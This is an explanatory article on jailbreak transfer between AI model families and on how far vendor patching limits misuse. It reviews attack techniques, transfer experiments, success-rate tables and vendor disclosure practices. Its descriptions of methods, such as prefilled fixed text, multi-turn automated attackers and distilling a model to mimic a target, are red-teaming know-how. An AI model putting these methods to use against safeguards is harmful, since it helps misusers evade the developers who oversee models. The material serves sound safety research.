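# How much post-deployment patching matters when jailbreaks transfer across model families

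## Jailbreaks, patches and open weights

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards to obtain help the model would otherwise refuse. Suppose someone finds one that makes a company's chatbot give detailed help with a cyberattack, and posts it on social media. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers, so its engineers can block the technique for every user within days. This fix is a patch, meaning any change a developer makes after release to stop a known jailbreak, whether to the model, its filters or the standing instructions it runs under. Suppose the same text also works on another company's model, which anyone can download. That company can't change the copies already on other people's computers. The amount of misuse the first company's patch prevents then depends on whether attackers switch models and how much help they get from the other model.

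The example is invented, but its last part closely resembles a real case. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing it. It succeeded on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

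This result is limited in two ways. Both models come from one developer, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks that transfer between different companies' models. The researchers also used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have put a filter in front of the model, but it could not have intervened on a copy running on an attacker's machine.

### Hosted and open-weight models

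A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Users can reach a hosted model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, only through a company's servers, where the company can change it, filter it and log its use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the main families, and uses the term "open source" only for releases that also include the training data and code.

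Many open-weight models are also available as an online service, which the developer can patch even though it can't patch copies run elsewhere. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government AI institutes. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have patched Kimi K3 for everybody. Afterwards it could still patch its own service, but users could avoid the patch by running the original model elsewhere.

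Publishing weights is also permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers. Removal does not stop a motivated person who has kept a copy or finds a reposted one.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of text, and some of that knowledge is dangerous if misused. A model trained on virology papers, for example, may be better at helping with harmful biology. Developers then teach the model to refuse, first by showing it examples of good answers, then by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters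 prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for a bomb, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

Developers then use adversarial training to make the model harder to jailbreak, building their own attacks and training the model to handle them properly. But according to Bengio and colleagues, developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Training can also fail to carry over to situations it did not cover, and some researchers have found chatbots more prone to harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

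Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses what it knows, and leaves the knowledge in place. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, kept nearly all of its ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for a jailbreak to unlock.

### What counts as a jailbreak, and how researchers score one

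Jailbreaks fall into recognisable classes. Some disguise the request in a cipher or a little-used language. Others surround it with examples of a model complying, invent an authority who has approved it, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Many leading models now resist most of the older methods, though researchers keep finding new ones.

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a compliant answer, as judged by a person or another model. The rate depends on the attack as well as the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got compliant answers to 0.3% of direct requests, but to as many as 99.4% when they started the model's answer with the same short text each time. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand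 Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. A low attack success rate in one study is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a different attack.

The rate also leaves out effort, which matters a good deal for patching. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a way through the safeguards of every leading model it tested. Scoring models only as broken or unbroken would therefore have shown no improvement, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Extracting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models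 were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since benchmark scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to engineering investment. A defence that takes seven hours to break will probably deter many, but not all, of the people who would have spent ten minutes.

How much a jailbreak unlocks also matters. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. The fixed text for Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example, since it worked in every threat domain the researchers tried. Once such a text is public, a person with no skill can paste it in front of each request. A narrow jailbreak gets little beyond one kind of answer, so an attacker has to start again for the next task.

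It can be hard to say whether a narrow case is a jailbreak at all. In the episode that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers reportedly asked the model to fix insecure code after it had refused to review that code for security problems. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a critic who considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass of a safeguard.

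### The layers around a model

Trained refusals are only the innermost defence of a hosted model. A company can add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests, reasoning or answers and can block them. It can also keep logs and search them for patterns that no single message would reveal, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Bengio and colleagues call this combination "defence-in-depth". The classifier may catch a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals, and the logs may contain traces of one that gets past both. Each layer has weaknesses. Filters, for example, use computing power and can themselves be attacked.

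Almost none of this travels with the weights.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, and the company can retrain them | Present at download, but the user can remove them |
| Safety classifiers | Present if the company runs them | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Logs and monitoring | Available to the company | The developer sees nothing |
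| Account bans | The company can cut a user off | There is no account to close |
| Later patches | Reach every user of the service | Reach only those who choose to update |

A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can put back its own filters and logs, and a responsible one will, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, but nobody can revoke access to a model that is already on someone's disk.

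Even the one safeguard that comes with the download, the model's trained refusals, is fragile, because fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small set of examples) can undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, lists both fine-tuning and jailbreaking as ways past built-in safeguards. A technically able attacker with the weights may therefore not need a jailbreak. Jailbreaks on open-weight models matter most for people who lack the skill, hardware or patience to retrain a model, and they are probably a much larger group.

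### Two directions of transfer

A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model (the target) other than the one it was developed on (the source). This is called verbatim transfer if the exact prompt works on the target, as it did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and mechanism transfer if the attacker has to rewrite the prompt but can keep the underlying idea. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that an automated attack system generated against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The same prompt also drew unsafe answers from a 125-million-parameter model with a different architecture.

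Attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then use it on a hosted one. On their own machine they can make as many attempts as they like and inspect the model's internal workings, with no company keeping logs or closing accounts. They use the hosted model only once the prompt is finished. Bengio and colleagues point out that such flaws are harder to find by working on closed models alone, because those models are monitored. A guest on a podcast from the security news site CyberScoop, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems.

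Jailbreaks do not transfer equally well to every target. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on an open-weight Qwen model and tried them on many others. Several open-weight families were the most susceptible, Google's Gemini models were in between, and the hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the least affected. The experiments could not separate the effect of better training from that of the filters around the models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also provides evidence that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models that resemble each other internally. Patching is useful when attacks developed on open-weight models are used against hosted ones, because the owner of a hosted model can still change it.

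Jailbreaks can also transfer from a hosted model to an open-weight one, and patching helps much less in this case. After a company blocks a jailbreak on its commercial chatbot, anyone who has the text can still try it on every model available for download. The patch protects only the company's own model, though that model may be more dangerous than the open-weight ones. There is less evidence for transfer in this direction. *JailBound* started from an open-weight model, and the study of shared representations compared 20 open-weight models with one another, so neither measured how often a jailbreak that a company has patched still works elsewhere.

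### Whether the other model can do enough

Even a jailbreak that transfers perfectly gives an attacker only the capabilities the target model has. OpenAI tested this limit before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks and hacking exercises, assuming that a determined attacker would do the same. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level for biology. Because an attacker could remove the refusals, the danger of the weights depended on the model's capability. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product and comparing it with models that are now well out of date.

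In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a joint British and American test, which simulated an attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate the gap. The two institutes that ran the test still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own, once someone had directed it and given it a foothold in the network. A patch on a better model may change very little for an attacker with a target like that, but it could matter a great deal to one who needs the skills tested in the last third of the exercise.

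Policy analysts discuss this difference in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release or jailbreak adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Each capable open-weight release raises that baseline.

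## Why jailbreaks transfer between model families, and how often

Published estimates of how often jailbreaks transfer range from zero to nearly 100%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers set up their experiments and what they count as a success.

### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers who test transfer have to choose a judge, how many tries each request gets, and whether the attacker may adjust to the target's answers. They can then calculate a transfer rate in several ways. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* counts a prompt as transferable only if it succeeds on both models. *JailBound* uses the share of all prompts that succeed on the target, whether or not they worked on the source. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*,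 take the prompts that were strong on the source and average how well they do on the target.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A team writes jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests, and 60 of them work on the source model. The team then tries all 100 once on the target model, and 20 work, including 18 that worked on the source. Two more tries at each prompt bring the total to 34, and letting the attacker rewrite a prompt after each refusal brings it to 50. A stricter judge rejects 8 of the 20 first-try successes as too vague to be useful.

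| What the team reports | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that work on the target | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Prompts that work on both models | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Source successes that also work on the target | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Prompts that work at least once in three tries | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| Requests that succeed when the attacker can rewrite | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Prompts that work on the target, stricter judge | 12 of 100 | 12% |

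All six rates are honest descriptions of the same attack on the same two models.

Real experiments show similar swings. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, scored several attacks with three judges. One older attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 64% of requests according to the first judge, 59% according to the second and 41% according to the third. The third judge counted an answer only if it got the maximum harmfulness score and directly addressed the request. The number of tries mattered about as much. Their own attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 71% of requests with one try and 87% with three.

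Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges considerably overstate transfer because they often count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful.

### The early evidence

Interest in transfer between language models grew sharply in 2023, when Zou and colleagues added short strings of apparent gibberish, known as adversarial suffixes, to the end of harmful requests. They had used a search algorithm to optimise the suffixes on open-weight models, and the suffixes also worked on hosted ones. Later papers give quite different figures for the size of the effect. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* gives success rates of over 45% on Claude 1 and GPT-4 and over 85% on GPT-3.5, for suffixes developed on two open-weight models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, cite an effect of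 around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 24% is for suffixes developed on one model and measures the change in a score for harmful helpfulness.

In 2024 the evidence for transfer became less clear. Two teams independently tried to transfer jailbreaks hidden in images between models that accept both images and text, and neither found convincing transfer. Angell and colleagues, citing work from that year, describe the transfer of text jailbreaks as inconsistent and sometimes elusive too, especially against models with heavy safety training.

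All of these models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results are still useful because a good explanation of transfer has to account for both the successes and the failures.

### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues argue that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so models with similar representations share jailbreaks. (This is the study of shared representations mentioned in the previous section, under another title.)

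Each layer of a model turns every word or piece of a word in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Prompts that the model treats as similar get lists that are close together. Comparing two models' lists number by number makes little sense, because the lists may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things in each.

The researchers compared neighbourhoods instead. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each prompt's representation at its final token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 nearest neighbours among the other prompts in each model. Their similarity score is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in either. If the models shared 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33. They used harmless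 prompts so that the score would not depend on refusal mechanisms, which respond to sensitive content.

The researchers also needed to know how strong each jailbreak was on the source model. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models, about two million answers in all. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

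A jailbreak's strength is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. A prompt that scores 0 nine times and 0.9 once has a strength of only 0.09 but a success of 0.9. The difference matters because an attacker who can try ten times may need only one high-scoring answer.

For each pair of models, the researchers tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

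No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs had high values, so similarity seems to be sufficient for predictable transfer but not necessary. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This result shows how predictable transfer is, but the study can't be used to estimate what share of jailbreaks transfer. The AUROC could be close to 1 even if only 1% of jailbreaks worked on the target model, as long as those were the strongest on the source model.

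#### From correlation to cause

Similarity might correlate with transfer without causing it. For example, models that represent text alike may also have had similar safety training. To test for a causal link, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer increased.

They did this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In three experiments, they trained the source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus about 5,000 of the source's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. They never sent the target harmful requests, so the source was not trained on the target's responses to them.

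Similarity rose in all three experiments. The largest increase came from training a Qwen model to imitate a Gemma model, which raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. Transfer also rose, for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new attacks that the researchers optimised on the imitating model. It rose at every threshold they used to define a strong jailbreak. Distillation between models of the same family, which were already alike, had almost no effect on similarity.

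This is fairly good evidence that making models more alike makes jailbreaks transfer better, but weaker evidence that representations are the cause, because imitation also changes a model's style and behavior. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. The training may also have changed which prompts counted as strong on the source model, so the averages before and after training may cover somewhat different prompts.

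An attacker who copied this experiment would ask the hosted model only ordinary questions before sending the finished prompt, so the company's logs would show nothing suspicious until then. If the company retrained its model to resist that prompt, the attacker could imitate the new version. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. However, every model in the experiment was open-weight, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a hosted model with filters.

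### Why prompts transfer when internal changes do not

Attacks on a model's internal representations hardly transfer, even if shared representations help jailbreaks transfer. Gupta and colleagues explain this by distinguishing attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change the numbers inside it.

A very simple model might turn each prompt into two numbers and refuse if the first is above zero. A harmful prompt gives (3, 1), so the model refuses. A second model does the same calculation but stores the numbers in the opposite order. It gets (1, 3) for the same prompt and refuses if the second number is above zero.

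If an attacker finds a rewording that moves the first model to (−1, 1), the same rewording moves the second model to (1, −1), and both models answer. If the attacker instead leaves the prompt alone and subtracts 4 from the first number inside each model, the first model moves to (−1, 1) and answers, but the second moves to (−3, 3) and still refuses. The rewording transfers because each model translates words into numbers in its own way, while the effect of the internal change depends on how a particular model stores information.

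Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let the first model's output be $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. The second model has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects them equally. Adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ but the second's by

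$$w \cdot (Q\delta),$$

which is usually a different number. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first model has an effect on the second that averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its original size. It is also as likely to push in the wrong direction as the right one. With 4,096 dimensions, the average effect is a little over 1% of the original.

Real models are never exact copies of each other, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the ones the researchers had attacked, or slightly less often. Changes to the inner layers worked much less often on other classifiers.

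They then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These prompts could jailbreak the model they targeted but mostly had no effect on other models, even those with representations of the same length. Transfer improved when two models' representations were closely aligned.

The same distinction may explain the failures of 2024. In many models that accept images, a separate component converts the picture into numbers and passes them to a language model, so an image affects the language model more like an internal change than like words. When Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 such models with text suffixes instead, the attacks did transfer, though very unevenly. They developed each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14, where success rates for a single attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer appeared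 stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

These findings fit the work on similarity. Angell and colleagues' score depends only on which prompts are neighbours in a model's representations, so rotating or rescaling those representations does not affect it. The two simple models above would get a perfect similarity score, and prompts would transfer between them even though internal changes would not transfer.

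This narrows the patching problem. Users of a hosted model can send it text and images but cannot edit its internals. Someone who edits the internals of an open-weight model has to repeat the work for the next model. Text jailbreaks are the ones that transfer, and they are also the easiest to post online.

### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They relied on the earlier discovery of a "refusal direction", which researchers compute by averaging a model's representations of many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Shifting a prompt's representation along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, even if the prompt is harmless,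 while shifting it the opposite way makes refusal less likely.

The team generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. In three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed a request away from the refusal direction. With the other factors at their average levels, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in a small Qwen model and about 3 in a small Llama 3.2 model.

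The exception was Vicuna, an older model, where the request mattered more than the suffix. Requests that already pointed strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak. In all four models, similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

To test whether the push helped cause success, Ball and colleagues changed the search algorithm to favour suffixes with a larger push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but fell below its starting level when they gave the push too much weight. The increase supports their explanation, though it was small in absolute terms.

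Most of this work concerns suffixes that carry over from one request to another on the same model. The team tested only one pair of models from different families, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes developed on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. The push away from refusal again predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama to Qwen. Too few transferred from Qwen to Llama to tell what mattered there.

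### Measured rates within and across families

Two studies from 2026 provide rates for a wider range of models. They used quite different attacks.

He and colleagues trained a small model to attack other models. It talks with the target for up to five turns and chooses each message based on the target's last answer. The researchers trained the attacker against one model, then used it against others without further training. Its messages change with every target, so the attacker is transferring a learned strategy.

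*JailBound* is closer to a test of verbatim transfer because it sends prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B to other models unchanged. Its search changes numbers inside the Qwen model, and the method then has to convert these back into words so that other models can read the prompt. That conversion lowered the success rate on the Qwen model itself by about 7 percentage points.

The table gives the share of requests that succeeded with one try. The *JailBound* figures are averages over two versions of its search.

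| Study | Source model | Target model | Relationship | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 64% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Different family | 45% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Different family | 43% |
| He and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Same family | 75% |
| He and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1-mini (hosted) | Same developer | 76% |
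| He and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen2.5-7B | Different family | 85% |
| He and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B | Different family | 56% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | Same developer | 70% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Same developer | 61% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Same family | 42% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Different family | 41% |
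| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | Different family | 36% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 (hosted) | Different family | 30% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | Different family | 21% |

The hosted targets (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) all date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with models that may be much harder or easier to attack. So the rates are better evidence of the pattern of transfer than of how often a jailbreak would work on a leading model today.

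Jailbreaks sometimes transfer better between models in the same family. The attacker that practised on Qwen2.5-7B did clearly better on larger Qwen models than on Llama or gpt-oss. But the attacker that practised on gpt-oss-20b did better on Qwen2.5-7B than on the larger gpt-oss model, and the *JailBound* prompts worked about equally well on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. How well the target resists attacks in general seems to matter at least as much as whether it belongs to the same family as the source.

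#### How much of the success is really transfer

Some of these attacks would have worked without any training on the source model. Before training, He and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 23% of requests against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on Qwen2.5-7B raised those rates by 21 and 22 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-7B itself, the gain was 43 points, from 45% to 88%. By this measure, about half of the attacker's improvement carried over to the other families.

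The same caution applies to *JailBound*. Before any optimisation, its prompts succeeded on 16% to 35% of requests to six of the open-weight targets. The versions optimised on Qwen2.5-14B did 20 to 28 percentage points better. The study gives no comparable starting rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is hard to know how much of the 21% came from the optimisation on Qwen.

Attackers can also fit their methods too closely to one model. In experiments by He and colleagues, penalising the attacker whenever the practice model refused made it better against that model but worse against others. For an attacker that practised on Gemma 3 27B, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 31%. One likely reason is that models react differently to a clumsy opening. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, whereas attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

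An attacker trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 91% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B, which it had not seen in training, and on 75% to 80% of requests on four hosted models from OpenAI and Google.

*JailBound* also suggests that a jailbreak's strength on the source model is an incomplete guide to how well it transfers. One version of its search looks for prompts that are strong and stable, and the other for prompts where a small change can flip the model between refusing and answering. The first version generally did better on the model it was attacking, but the second did better on every transfer target, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it succeeded on 26% of requests against 16% for the first. This doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, who compared individual prompts rather than search methods.

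#### From well-defended models to weaker ones

Transfer rates also depend on the direction of transfer. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-20b worked on 85% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B, but attacks developed on Qwen2.5-7B worked on only 43% of requests on gpt-oss-20b. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 89% in one direction and 45% in the other. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry with suffixes. In each case, attacks transferred more easily from the model that was harder to jailbreak to the easier one.

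Because open-weight models are generally easier to break, a jailbreak that got past a well-defended hosted model may well work on them too, even after the company has patched the hosted model. None of these experiments tested this directly, and a jailbreak designed mainly to get past a hosted model's filters might be needlessly complicated for a model without any. Still, the evidence suggests that the success rate in this direction is probably higher than the 21% to 36% that *JailBound* found for transfer from an open-weight model to hosted ones.

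### Exact prompts and the ideas behind them

A patch can stop an exact prompt without stopping the technique behind it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI tested hosted models with jailbreak techniques collected from papers, code repositories, social media and forums. They rewrote most of them before use because they expected companies to have already patched the exact prompts that were widely circulated. They believe jailbreaks transfer through their underlying mechanism, adapted to a new prompt.

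This was a reason for the test design, and the team did not measure how much better the rewritten prompts worked. It is plausible, though, because a developer can easily train a model or filter to recognise a well-known piece of text. Developers do not always do so, and the jailbreak that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been public since the previous model.

The number of possible rewrites makes it difficult to patch every version. Timm and colleagues sorted their collection into 67 basic techniques, such as setting up a fictional document. The team counted more than 100 million valid combinations of these techniques. Blocking one combination does little about the rest unless the fix also covers the techniques involved.

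The researchers tested 1,500 combinations on hosted models in June and July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An experienced tester assembled 500 of the combinations without tailoring them to any model. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

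Since there were only 500 combinations, those two numbers mean that at least 116 were universal on both models. That is at least half of those that were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 30% of those on Grok 4.5. The combinations were fixed in advance, so this is verbatim transfer between two companies' hosted models. The overlap may be less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because a combination could have been universal for cyberattacks on one model and for explosives on the other.

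The team highlighted three techniques that raised success rates consistently across both models and all the threat areas, and three whose effects depended on the model and the area. If this pattern holds more generally, a company would get more protection from defending against the broadly effective techniques than from blocking prompts one at a time, and attackers who switch models would probably try those techniques first.

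However, none of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 did not meet the researchers' threshold on these two models, although some may have succeeded on individual requests. The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher. Even so, the contrast shows that jailbreaks do not reliably transfer between leading hosted models. The experiment did not separate the effect of the models' training from that of the filters around them.

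Tests by Timm and colleagues in July 2026 are evidence against a claim from the same month that one technique was effective on all the leading models, if the claim means that a fixed prompt works everywhere. The researchers tried a broad sample of public techniques and found none that was universal on the most resistant models. They can't rule out such a prompt, because they sampled a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target.

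The claim is more believable if it means that one general method can break every model once an attacker adapts it to each. The attacker built by He and colleagues came close to this with the hosted models of 2024 and 2025. With five tries per request, it succeeded on 97% of requests on GPT-4o and 93% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To establish either version of the claim for current models, someone would need to publish success rates for named model versions, along with the number of tries, the judge and how far they rewrote the prompt for each target. Without those details, a demonstration on a few requests would show that each model has a weakness, but not that the models share the same weakness or that a single patch would fail to fix it.

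## How a vendor learns of a jailbreak and patches it

A company can patch a jailbreak only after learning of it, whether from its own logs, social media, or a researcher's report. It then has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, build a defence that also covers likely variations, and check that the defence doesn't block too many harmless requests.

### How companies find out

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a well-prepared company might find jailbreaks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they report and watches the internet for others. It employs a red team, a group hired to attack the model, for as long as the model is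 in service. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when an amateur could afford them.

Developers can also learn of jailbreaks from classifiers that screen the model's answers. If a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals but the classifier blocks the answer, the developer gets an example of a promising attack before anyone has received the harmful text.

Real companies are less welcoming to outside reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. The table shows the situation they described in August 2026.

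| Company | What a researcher with a jailbreak could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apply to a bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Apply to a similar programme on similar terms, or report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through an open, unpaid programme with no such agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Flag an answer inside the product, since its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
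| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Write to a safety email address, since its bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | Nothing specific, since its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the xAI address about a universal jailbreak. The message contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

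Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They do not show that this explains any particular silence, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Researchers face legal risks too, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks most companies' usage policies, and the protections companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

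Unreported jailbreaks are a bigger problem for patching. An attacker who finds one and tells nobody can keep using it unless the vendor's own monitoring detects it.

### Deciding how serious it is

Once a company has a report, it has to decide whether the jailbreak is real and how much harm it could do. The company and the finder often disagree. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic judged that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content.

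Only Anthropic can search its own logs, so it could check things here that no outsider could, but it was also assessing its own work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, which differ so much that a top-severity finding at one company might barely interest another. Companies also advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to give jailbreaks low severity grades. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, but even so, its staff find that developers contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2026, may settle some of these disputes in that domain.

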